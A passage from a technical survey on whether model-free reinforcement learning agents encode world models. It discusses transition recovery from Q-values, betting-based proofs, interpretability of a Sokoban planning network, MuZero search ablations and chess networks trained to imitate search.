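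### How many goals are enough

If every action has exactly one outcome, the extractor only has to find the state whose column in M matches the action's Q-values. The six-state example used this method with a single goal, dividing by 0.9 to recover the transitions. The method works whenever no two states have the same column. Letcher and colleagues prove that a randomly chosen reward function meets this condition with probability one.

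But people don't choose rewards at random. In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. You can then tell from the Q-values whether a move brings the agent closer to the exit, but not which square it leads to. Adding a small random amount to each reward would break these ties.

Random outcomes and continuous states require more goals:

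| Environment | Goals that are enough to determine the transitions |
|---|---|
| Finite, one outcome per action | One, with almost any rewards |
| Finite, at most N outcomes per action | N − 1 if the analyst knows which outcomes are possible, otherwise 2N − 1, with almost any rewards |
| Finite, any state may follow | As many as there are states, with almost any rewards (one fewer if the analyst uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1) |
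| Continuous, one outcome per action | A large but finite number if the reward fades smoothly with distance from the goal; goals covering the whole space if the reward is all-or-nothing |
| Continuous, random outcomes | A whole region of goals for smooth rewards; goals covering the whole space for all-or-nothing rewards |

The proofs for the last row apply only to agents that follow a single policy but estimate its value for many goals. Letcher and colleagues leave open the case where the policy also changes with the goal.

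Some agents estimate values for a single reward under several discount factors or several policies. Letcher and colleagues prove that these values are not generally a substitute for values for several goals when recovering transitions. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments whose transitions cannot be determined from the Q-values for one reward, even if those Q-values cover every policy and discount factor.

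Different transition models can produce the same Q-values. In a small example environment, an action in state 0 leads to one of three states, which give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 on arrival. From each of these, every action leads back to state 0. The three states have identical futures, so the action's outcome probabilities affect the Q-values only through the average reward. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0, 0.3) both give an average of 0.7, so the Q-values are the same under every policy and discount factor. With a second reward function that gives 0, 1 and 0.5, the averages are 0.3 and 0.15, so the Q-values differ.

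Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already inverted the values for a single reward, assuming that each action has one outcome and that the analyst knows the reward and the discount factor. Solving the Bellman equation for the next state gives

s′ = V⁻¹( (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ )

where V⁻¹ looks up the state that has a given value. With a finite number of states, this requires all values to be different, but the values need not be exact. If the smallest gap between two states' values is δ, the method finds the right successor as long as the errors stay below δ / (2/γ + 2). In the six-state example, the closest values are 0.81 and 0.9, so errors of up to about 0.02 would do no harm. In a test with tables and precisely computed values, the method identified every successor correctly. Its accuracy fell as the values became less precise, in line with the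 theory.

For continuous states, Adamczyk requires the values of any two states to differ by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance between them. Letcher and colleagues object that this rarely holds in practice. A continuous value function over two or more dimensions can never satisfy the requirement, because it has contours along which the value stays the same, like altitude on a hillside. As a remedy, Adamczyk suggests combining several value functions. Each narrows the next state down to one contour, and the true next state must lie where the contours cross. This is the same idea as adding goals to M.

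### Four goals for a simulated arm

Letcher and colleagues tested P-learning on agents trained with a recent version of deep Q-learning. In a small grid world, one goal was enough to recover the transition model nearly perfectly when moves were deterministic. Four goals were enough when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

The continuous tasks were a harder test because the theorems require many more goals than the experiments used. In Reacher, the agent controls an arm with two joints, and the state consists of the two joint angles and their angular velocities. The agent trained on only four goals, each a fingertip position at a distance of 1 from the centre in a different direction. It received a reward only when the fingertip came within 0.2 of the goal.

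The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012, possibly because the extraction depends on how the values before and after an action are related rather than on their overall level. If every value in the six-state example were doubled, dividing by 0.9 would still match state 1 (16.2) with state 3 (18) and state 3 with state 5 (20). In Reacher the reward is zero almost everywhere, so errors in the overall level of the values would largely cancel out.

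New policies trained inside the extracted model were close to optimal at reaching target velocities. They also did well at reaching a fingertip position twice as far from the centre as any training goal, and specific joint angles, which the fingertip position alone does not determine. Successor features built from the original position goals could not have handled the angle and velocity tasks, because the best Q-values for those tasks are not weighted sums of the Q-values from training.

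The agent's values reveal velocities even though it was trained on positions. How soon the fingertip reaches a position depends on how fast the arm is already moving, so accurate values must depend on velocity too. A rough count suggests why four goals might be enough. The next state consists of four unknown numbers, and each goal supplies one equation.

Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on four position goals and another on four velocity goals in Mountain Car, the underpowered cart task from the LoCA tests. The models extracted from the two agents were almost identical, with an error of 0.00017 between them. Their error relative to the true dynamics was about 0.007, some 42 times as large.

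Letcher and colleagues also trained Reacher agents with networks of different widths and depths. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This doesn't show that a better model made the agents perform better, because larger networks can fit the Q-values more accurately, which would improve both the agent's choices and any model computed from its values.

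### What the extractor supplies

P-learning can't memorise the answers, which is the main problem with trained probes, because it isn't trained on real transitions. But it receives the reward function, which in Reacher includes the formula that converts joint angles into a fingertip position. The extractor for these tasks also allows only one outcome for each action. Finally, four nonlinear equations may have several solutions, and the extractor, being a neural network, tends to find a smooth one. This helps because real arms and carts move smoothly, but the preference for smooth solutions comes from the extractor, not the agent.

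The Mountain Car result is ambiguous for this reason. Letcher and colleagues take it as evidence that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But two models that are wrong in nearly the same way probably share a source of error, which could be the agents' common training algorithm or the extractor. If the extractor smoothed over a sharp change in the dynamics, such as the point where the cart hits a wall, it would do so for both agents.

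Several controls can separate the two contributions. One is to compare the extracted model with a model that predicts no change. As with the simulated robots described earlier, the no-change model would have a low error, so the figure of 0.00012 means little without this comparison. The successful new policies partly answer this concern, since nobody could use a no-change model to plan how to reach a target velocity.

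A second control is to run P-learning on an untrained network, or on Q-values shuffled among actions. Either should produce a useless model. A third is to repeat the extraction with different initial guesses and different kinds of network. Where the resulting models disagree, the Q-values did not determine the predicted transition.

The most informative control would change the environment. If researchers trained an agent on an arm with one motor reversed, the extracted model should show that motor working in reverse. A preference for smooth functions could not produce this result, because the normal and reversed dynamics are equally smooth.

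### Reading probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues recover the transition function without using values. Their agent takes instructions made up of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. The number of sub-goals in a row is the goal's depth, n. The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, and every state must be reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

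|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.6, and an analyst wants to find this number. The analyst gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- begin with action A, then try action a in state s 25 times and arrive in s′ at most k times;
- begin with action B, then try action a in state s 25 times and arrive in s′ more than k times.

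The agent's first action commits it to one side of the bet. If k is 14, the chance of at most 14 arrivals is 0.41 and the chance of more is 0.59, so the best agent begins with B. If k is 15, the chances are 0.58 and 0.42, so it begins with A. The analyst raises k from 0 until the agent switches from B to A, which happens here at 15 and gives an estimate of 15/25 = 0.6.

A less reliable agent might switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.3, it could switch anywhere from 14 to 16, so the estimate would lie between 0.56 and 0.64.

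Each trial consists of two sub-goals, namely taking action a in state s and then arriving in the right place. With the first action, 25 trials make a goal of depth 51. For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent that never falls short of the best possible performance, the bound is

√( 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 1) ) = √0.01 = 0.1

With a failure rate of 0.9, the bound is 0.32 at this depth and falls to 0.1 for goals of depth 501. So even if an agent usually fails, its choices must reflect the transitions accurately when its goals are long enough. The bound is less useful for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 at depth 51, so the agent's policy might not distinguish a rare transition from an impossible one.

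### Short-sighted agents and the experiments

The theorem gives no useful bound for myopic agents, whose goals have a depth of 1 and so must be reached on the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that no method can get one from such an agent's choices. Suppose actions A and B both lead to s′ with the same probability p. An agent that always picks A when asked to reach s′ is optimal whether p is 0.1 or 0.9, so its choices can't reveal p. In general, a myopic agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. Longer goals reveal more because the analyst can use them to compare the probability of a transition with a chosen threshold.

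Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. The bets were simpler than those in the proof. One side required an unbroken run of arrivals in s′, and the other an unbroken run of arrivals elsewhere. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were as follows:

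| Maximum goal depth | After 500 steps of experience | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 hardly improved the estimates, but more experience improved them greatly, so the remaining error probably came from the agent rather than the procedure. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked well on average.

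However, these agents were model-based. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used them to choose a side of each bet. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has, but not that model-free training produces one.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the agent never chooses at random. If the agent does choose at random, the analyst looks at which first action it favours. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a fair coin for every bet succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices carry no information. The bound is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for a probability of 0.5, 25 trials and no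 failures.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. Suppose the probability of arriving in s′ is 0.2. An agent would rather bet on seven misses in a row (0.8⁷ = 0.21) than on one arrival, but would rather bet on one arrival than on eight misses (0.8⁸ = 0.17). These two choices show that the probability is between about 0.19 and 0.20. With bets of this kind, the error shrinks roughly as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, whereas the original bound shrinks as 1/√n.

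The other assumption is that the agent can see the full state. Cifuentes proves that the theorem for randomising agents holds without this assumption, even if all states look the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to true states and set no time limit. An agent that moves at random will eventually have tried action a in state s 25 times, so it wins the bet with the same probability as an agent that can see the state. The agent only needs to make an informed choice for its first action, which requires knowing the transition probability and doing some arithmetic.

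Cifuentes points out that an agent may achieve such a goal without realising it, and that a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false. The theorem also depends on defining goals by true states. If goals refer to what the agent observes and all states look alike, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it.

### From "recoverable" to "contains"

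Richens and colleagues say their result shows that general agents contain world models, and there is a good argument for this wording. Their procedure is the same for every agent and environment and receives no data from the environment, so the information about the transitions must come from the agent. Since the agent's choices depend on its activations, the activations must carry that information too.

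People often cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller acts deterministically. A controller that does the same thing in every state is deterministic, but nobody could learn anything about the environment from it.

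But an agent can carry information about the transitions without representing them in any recognisable form. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 trials, k can take 26 values, so there are 52,000 possible bets. An agent could look up its first action for each bet in a table, then follow stored directions back to the relevant state after each trial. The analyst could recover the transition probabilities from this agent's policy by finding where the entries switch from B to A. Yet no single entry is a transition probability, and the agent reads only one entry when it chooses its first action.

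A defender of the stronger reading can reply that no real agent could store a separate answer for every goal. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent that handles all of them has to compute its answers from something more compact. The transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. This argument about real networks is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem. The proofs use only a small subset of goals, and in Cifuentes's version the number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to n. The result therefore applies to more agents, including some that could have memorised the answers.

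The same gap exists for models recovered from Q-values. P-learning combines values from different states and goals, while the agent compares only the Q-values for its current state and goal. Suppose a door closes and the agent's Q-values have not yet changed. The recovered model will still show the door as open, and the agent will still walk towards the door. A person could correct the door's entry in the recovered model and plan another route, but this would not change the agent's behaviour. The same is true of transitions recovered from a successor representation.

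Letcher and colleagues sometimes informally call the extracted model the agent's beliefs, which is misleading if we expect beliefs to guide action when goals change. The policies that reached target velocities came from a separate planning program, not from the Reacher agent. These abilities belong to the agent, the extractor and the planner together, although they call them hidden generalisation capabilities of the agent.

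Under similar conditions, P-learning finds a unique model even for arbitrary Q-values, such as those of a half-trained network, so the existence of a compatible model doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. The relevant questions are whether the model is accurate and whether the extractor could have achieved that accuracy without the agent.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and they see this as a reason to build model-based ones. The theorem supports that conclusion only if "model-free" means that the agent's policy carries no information about the transitions. It does not rule out any training procedure, and it does not show that fitting a model explicitly would be easier.

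### Agents with a single reward

Most model-free agents fall outside these results. An agent that plays an Atari game pursues one score and takes no instructions, so nobody can offer it the bets that Richens and colleagues use. Letcher and colleagues, who include Richens, also criticise the earlier theorem for requiring skill at a very large number of multi-step goals, which grows with their depth, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. In practice, agents usually train on single-step goals, such as reaching a given position.

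The theorem about Q-values covers some agents with a single reward, if the environment is finite and each action has one outcome. But it requires every state to have a different value, and in a video game many screens have almost the same value. Small errors in the Q-values would be enough to match an action with the wrong screen. The theory also doesn't cover agents that learn a policy without Q-values or agents that see only part of the state. Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning on very large finite environments.

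The theorems give conditions under which recovery must succeed, so they don't show that agents with a single reward lack a model. An agent that doesn't meet the conditions may still encode the dynamics in its activations.

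## Looking inside agents trained without a model

Researchers have looked for such dynamics most thoroughly in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. Neither P-learning nor the bets of Richens and colleagues apply to this agent, so researchers read its activations, edit them and examine its weights.

### Thinking time in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid of walls and floor squares and pushes boxes by walking into them. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The levels in these experiments are small, with four boxes in an 8 × 8 area. But the training set contains 900,000 levels and the test levels are new, so an agent can't succeed by memorising solutions.

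Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network called DRC (for "deep repeated ConvLSTM") to play the game. Its memory has the same layout as the board and holds a list of numbers for each square. At each update, the network recomputes a square's numbers from its current numbers, those of its neighbours and a summary of the whole board, using the same weights for every square. The standard version has three layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before every move. An actor-critic algorithm trains the network on reward alone.

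After a billion steps of experience, the network solved 99% of new levels. In the same setup, an agent that uses an explicit learned model to simulate future steps solved 84%, and a network with value iteration built into its structure solved 56%.

Guez and colleagues judge planning by its effects. They expect a planner to generalise to new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to compute. Their network, trained on levels with four boxes, lost only 3.5% of its performance on levels with seven. When it trained on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points.

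To test whether extra thinking time helps, researchers forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board doesn't change while they wait, so the agents gain up to 30 ticks of computation but no new information. Their performance on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times, improved by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory does not follow the layout of the board, did not improve.

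A table of cached values gives the same answer however long the agent waits, so the DRC network must keep computing during the delay. But the test doesn't show what it computes. The network's memory starts out blank, and any computation that needs more than three ticks would benefit from a delay. The network might be searching through possible moves or only gathering evidence about which moves usually work.

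### Routes in the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set out a procedure for finding out. They trained their own DRC agent for 250 million steps and proposed three conditions for saying that it plans:

- it forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
- it evaluates these plans by predicting their consequences;
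- the plans influence what it does.

None of these conditions requires a separate component that serves as the model.

Bush and colleagues expected a plan in Sokoban to consist of facts about individual squares. They trained linear probes to predict two facts about each square: the direction in which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each answer is up, down, left, right or never, and the researchers learn the correct one only by watching the agent finish the level.

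Each probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square and computes a weighted sum for each of the five answers, so it has 160 weights. As a baseline, Bush and colleagues trained probes on the raw board. "Never" is correct for most squares, so a probe could be highly accurate without finding a single route. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. Averaging their scores over the five answers gives the following results, where 1 is perfect:

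| What the probe reads | Agent's next step onto the square | Next push of a box off the square |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3 × 3 patch of the raw board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| One square of the second layer's memory | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Whether a box will leave a square depends on boxes, walls and targets elsewhere. A probe with 160 weights and no access to the other squares could not combine this information itself, so the network must have combined it and stored the result at the square.

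Bush and colleagues plotted the probes' outputs as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To watch the routes develop, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps (15 ticks) of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after every tick. Over those ticks, the decoded routes matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well in all three layers.

In individual levels, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once, and some later disappear. In one level, an early route would have pushed a box into a corridor and cut the agent off from another box. A longer route replaced it within a few ticks. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target until one route switched to a different target. These examples are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. They are weaker evidence than the probe scores,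 because the researchers chose them for illustration and inferred the reason for each change from the arrows.

A set of specially built levels provides more systematic evidence. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and a second box and target lie at the far end. If the agent makes the obvious push, the first box blocks the corridor and the level can't be finished. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor had 2 squares. To solve half, it needed two extra time steps when the corridor had 10 squares and three when it had 14. In the decoded routes, a path grows back from the far end of the corridor, and the obvious push disappears from the plan when this path reaches the entrance. This may explain why the agent needed more time for longer corridors.

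### Editing the routes

To test whether the routes influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues changed them. The probe's weights for an answer k form a list of 32 numbers, wₖ. Adding this list to the numbers g that the network stores for a square moves them towards that answer:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, and tried to make the agent use the long one. They added the numbers for "never" to the squares on the short route and the numbers for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The routes were for the agent in 200 levels and for a box in another 200. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random numbers of similar overall size.

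| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random results are averages over five sets of random numbers, and results varied greatly between sets. For agent routes in the third layer, the standard deviation was 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one random set succeeded on more than two-thirds of the levels. Any disturbance on the short route may sometimes keep the agent off it. The box routes in the third layer are better evidence, since random edits almost never worked there.

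Another experiment used 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without extra time. Bush and colleagues edited the agent's representation of the corridor entrance to encode that the agent would step onto it. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent solved many of the levels. The edit concerned only the agent's path, but the agent also changed what it did with the box, as the rules of the game require, pushing it out of the way instead of into the entrance.

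### Path channels and kernels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identified the parts that represent the routes in a different DRC agent, which had trained on images of the board for 2 billion steps. The agent's three layers have 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square and so forms a map of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and classified 59 as path channels. For example, a strong activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two pushes in different directions from the same square.

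The researchers then erased the information that groups of channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also edited the box channels to make the agent take a different action, which worked in 86.3% of cases.

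Small grids of weights, called kernels, connect the channels. They determine how an activation at one square affects the squares around it at the next update. A push to the right moves a box from (x, y) to (x + 1, y). In the "box right" channels, one kernel carries activation one square to the right, which matches this effect, and another carries it one square to the left, which reverses it. If R is the activation in such a channel and w the strength of the connection, a simplified version of the update adds

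w [ R(x − 1, y) + R(x + 1, y) ]

to the activation at (x, y). Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model.

Suppose a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is square 5. The complete plan marks squares 1 to 4 in the "box right" channel. Other kernels use the image to mark square 1, where the box is, and square 4, next to the target. One update then completes the plan by extending the route forwards to square 2 and backwards to square 3. Extending it only forwards from the box would take three updates.

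Other kernels carry activation from one direction's channel to another's, which allows routes to turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it. The network partly derives the agent's path from the box's route. For instance, one "agent down" channel copies a "box down" channel but shifts it one square up, to where the agent must stand to push the box down.

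Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which stop a route from growing into them. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along a route that has reached a dead end. The route fades, and an alternative can grow from an earlier turning point. When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other, so only the stronger route stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections that cause this suppression left both routes active.

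To test the account of dead ends, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative activations at a wall to positive ones. The network then produced a route through the wall. They repeated the edit at points in 512 levels where part of a route had faded next to a negative activation. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

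The mechanism also explains why the network couldn't solve a zigzag level on boards larger than 15 × 15. Activation weakens as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve such levels on boards of up to 25 × 25.

The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points, and these developed similar path channels and extension kernels. Bush and colleagues trained their agent separately and gave it symbols instead of images, so the finding that a DRC agent stores editable routes does not depend on one training run or one kind of input.

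### Predicting the agent or the environment

Both quantities that Bush and colleagues decoded describe the agent's own future behaviour, and cached predictions could supply them. For example, a successor representation that counted visits to squares would have an entry of zero for each square the agent will never step onto, which is where the correct probe answer is "never". A network might also learn to predict its usual route from the appearance of a board without encoding what would happen on any other route. The box probe does concern the environment, but it covers only the pushes that the agent goes on to make. Successful decoding therefore shows that the network encodes its future behaviour, but not that it encodes a transition function.

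Most of the edits do not show whether the agent has a world model either. An agent that followed stored arrows would also change course if the researchers changed the arrows, even if it had no information about what pushes do. The edit at the corridor entrance is harder to explain this way because it changed an action that the researchers had not edited. Still, training might have linked entering a corridor with pushing boxes aside, without any prediction of where the boxes would go.

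Bush and colleagues also showed the agent levels unlike any in its training. In some, the agent was missing from the board and could not act, so there was no future behaviour to predict, but the network still formed routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels the routes later vanished, which Bush and colleagues could not explain. The network also formed routes in levels with five or six boxes. These results are evidence against the network having memorised particular behaviour, but not against it having learned a general rule that turns the layout of a board into routes.

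In other levels, a wall appeared across a planned route after the agent had started. In all five published examples, the network replaced the route with one around the wall. This resembles the detour test that successor learners fail, but it is easier because the new wall is visible on the board. The network had trained on hundreds of thousands of layouts, so it might have treated the altered board as just another level. When a wall disappeared, opening a shorter route, the network adopted the new route in three examples. In two others it kept the old one, as if it were following a cached plan. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

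The kernels are the best answer to the objection because they apply to every square and to routes that the agent later abandons, so they don't merely record what it usually does. They relate a push to its effect on the box's position. The wall experiment comes close to the test for a used model, because the researchers altered an encoded fact about which moves are possible and the planned route changed accordingly.

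This evidence is limited because a 3 × 3 kernel can only pass information between adjacent squares, so the architecture already favours shifts of one square. Training contributed the match between the direction of the shift and the direction of the push. The kernels also aren't a complete model of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why a slight change in an obstacle's shape or the agent's position sometimes changes the plan. A more direct test would be to decode the agent's prediction of the board after an action it is not going to take, and check that prediction in a simulator.

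The Sokoban studies give good support to the second and third of the four claims for a partial model that covers how pushes move boxes and what blocks them. They also provide much of the evidence needed for the fourth, since candidate routes appear before the agent acts and changing them changes its actions. But the network does not seem to compare routes by the reward they would bring. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route, although every step reduces the reward. It normally favours short routes because they reach the target after fewer updates.

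### Navigation, foraging and missing observations

Sokoban suits this kind of network unusually well, because the memory has the same layout as the board, and the boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks, and in a residual network, which has no memory between moves. They also have preliminary results from a version of Pac-Man. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

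Erik Wijmans and colleagues studied a network without a built-in spatial layout in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023). Their agents had to reach given coordinates in simulated buildings and could sense only their own movement. They reached the goal about 95% of the time in buildings they had never visited, partly by following walls. A decoder could reconstruct a map of the surroundings from an agent's memory. A second agent given that memory took shortcuts that the first had not taken.

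The decoded map shows that the agent's memory encodes the layout of the building. The map describes the present state of the world, but it also contains information about dynamics, because a step into open space moves the agent and a step into a wall does not. The shortcuts show that agents use the memory to choose actions. However, the researchers transferred the whole memory, which may contain other useful information, so they did not test the map alone. A more specific test would be to edit a single wall in the encoded map and check whether the agent walks around it. The study does not establish that the agent compares possible paths before it moves.

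ForageWorld is a simulated environment where agents look for food that runs out and avoid predators while seeing only part of their surroundings. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) analyses the behaviour and neural activity of recurrent agents trained there with a model-free algorithm, and reports structured behaviour that resembles planning. This is weaker support for a world model than the Sokoban results, because an agent with a good memory and cached estimates of long-term reward could also return to productive places and avoid dangerous ones. Such behaviour doesn't establish the third or fourth claim unless editing the encoded dynamics also redirects the agent as predicted.

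In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019), Daniel Freeman, David Ha and Luke Metz often withheld the real observation from an agent and gave it the output of a second network instead. That network received the previous observation, real or generated, and the agent's action. The researchers trained both networks only to increase reward and never scored the second one on its predictions. It still learned to produce useful substitutes for the missing observations. In a cart-and-pole task, a new policy trained entirely inside the second network also worked in the real environment.

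This is good evidence that the agent encodes and uses a model, because the second network represents the effects of actions and the agent depends on that network's output whenever it can't see. It is weaker evidence that models arise without anyone building them in. Freeman and colleagues supplied a component that had the inputs and outputs of a model and made the agent rely on it, so only the training signal was model-free. The experiment also doesn't show planning, since the agent can react to a substitute observation as it would to a real one.

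Conversely, an agent with a component designed as a model may store some of its predictive information outside that component. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest this as one possible explanation for the high rewards that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned despite inaccurate predictions. The agents' policy and value networks might compensate for errors in the explicit model.

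## Deciding whether an agent plans

Deciding whether an agent plans requires evidence about what it computes when it chooses an action. Knowing its components and how well it performs is not enough, because an agent can contain a model but gain little from using it to choose actions, while an agent with no separate model can still search for a good move inside its network.

### What search adds to MuZero

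MuZero uses search to pick its moves and, during training, to supply the targets for its policy network. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these uses on and off separately. Their eight tasks were two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and three tasks with simulated bodies. They scored agents on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

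| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (training targets come from looking one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to pick moves during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both purposes during training, but not afterwards | 90.3% |
| During training and when tested | 100% |

An agent that searched throughout training and then acted directly from its policy network kept about 90% of the full score. In a second comparison, which left out Go, switching off search in fully trained agents lowered the score by 7.4 percentage points. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a task where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum), in which search during testing mattered a great deal.

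More search did not reliably improve scores. With 625 simulated paths per move, well above the usual number, the median score fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the model add up. Replacing the learned model with the true simulator raised the median by only about 2 points.

Planning with a perfect model can make an agent perform worse if the agent judges the predicted states badly. Hamrick and colleagues showed this with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without guidance from the policy. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search try each action once, and the agent then takes the one with the highest value. Using the true simulator, the agent did much worse than when it followed its policy, probably because its value estimates were poor for states it rarely visited.

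MuZero plans whenever its search runs, but in most of these tasks, training had already built most of the benefit of planning into the network's weights.

### Search absorbed in training

The main alternative to planning as an explanation of far-sighted behaviour is that a network has learned the results of past search or experience and now chooses an action in a single pass. Suppose the model-based learner in the six-state example calculates that it should start in state 1, and an engineer trains a network to copy that choice. If the rewards are then swapped, the model-based learner recalculates and starts in state 2, while the network still starts in state 1.

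This test isn't available in chess, because the rules and the goal never change. A network trained on the results of enough search can therefore play very well, as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) showed. Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, it estimates the value of each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

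The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of these started from positions in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. But in a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299 and its teacher 2711. By the usual rating formula, a gap that large means the network should win about 9% of the available points in games against its teacher.

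Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm. Their results show that the transformer approximates the algorithm's output, which a network could do without carrying out any of the same steps. The transformer also doesn't keep to a plan. In an overwhelmingly winning position, several moves fall into the top category of its value scale, and it sometimes switches between ways of winning without completing any of them. The researchers had to use Stockfish to break such ties.

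Chess also shows that a network that has learned from search can still benefit from more search. Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its policy network reached a rating of 2292 alone and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations per move.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Researchers have looked hardest for internal search in that policy network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer version of Leela without the external search program. This version is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

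Ruoss and colleagues list Leela under reinforcement learning, but this version was trained by supervised learning. Its policy learned to match the share of visits that an earlier network's search gave to each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a newer Leela network in the same way. Search programs that had the rules of chess produced the training targets for both Leela and the Stockfish imitator, so neither is a plain case of model-free learning, and look-ahead in these networks isn't evidence of what reward alone would produce.

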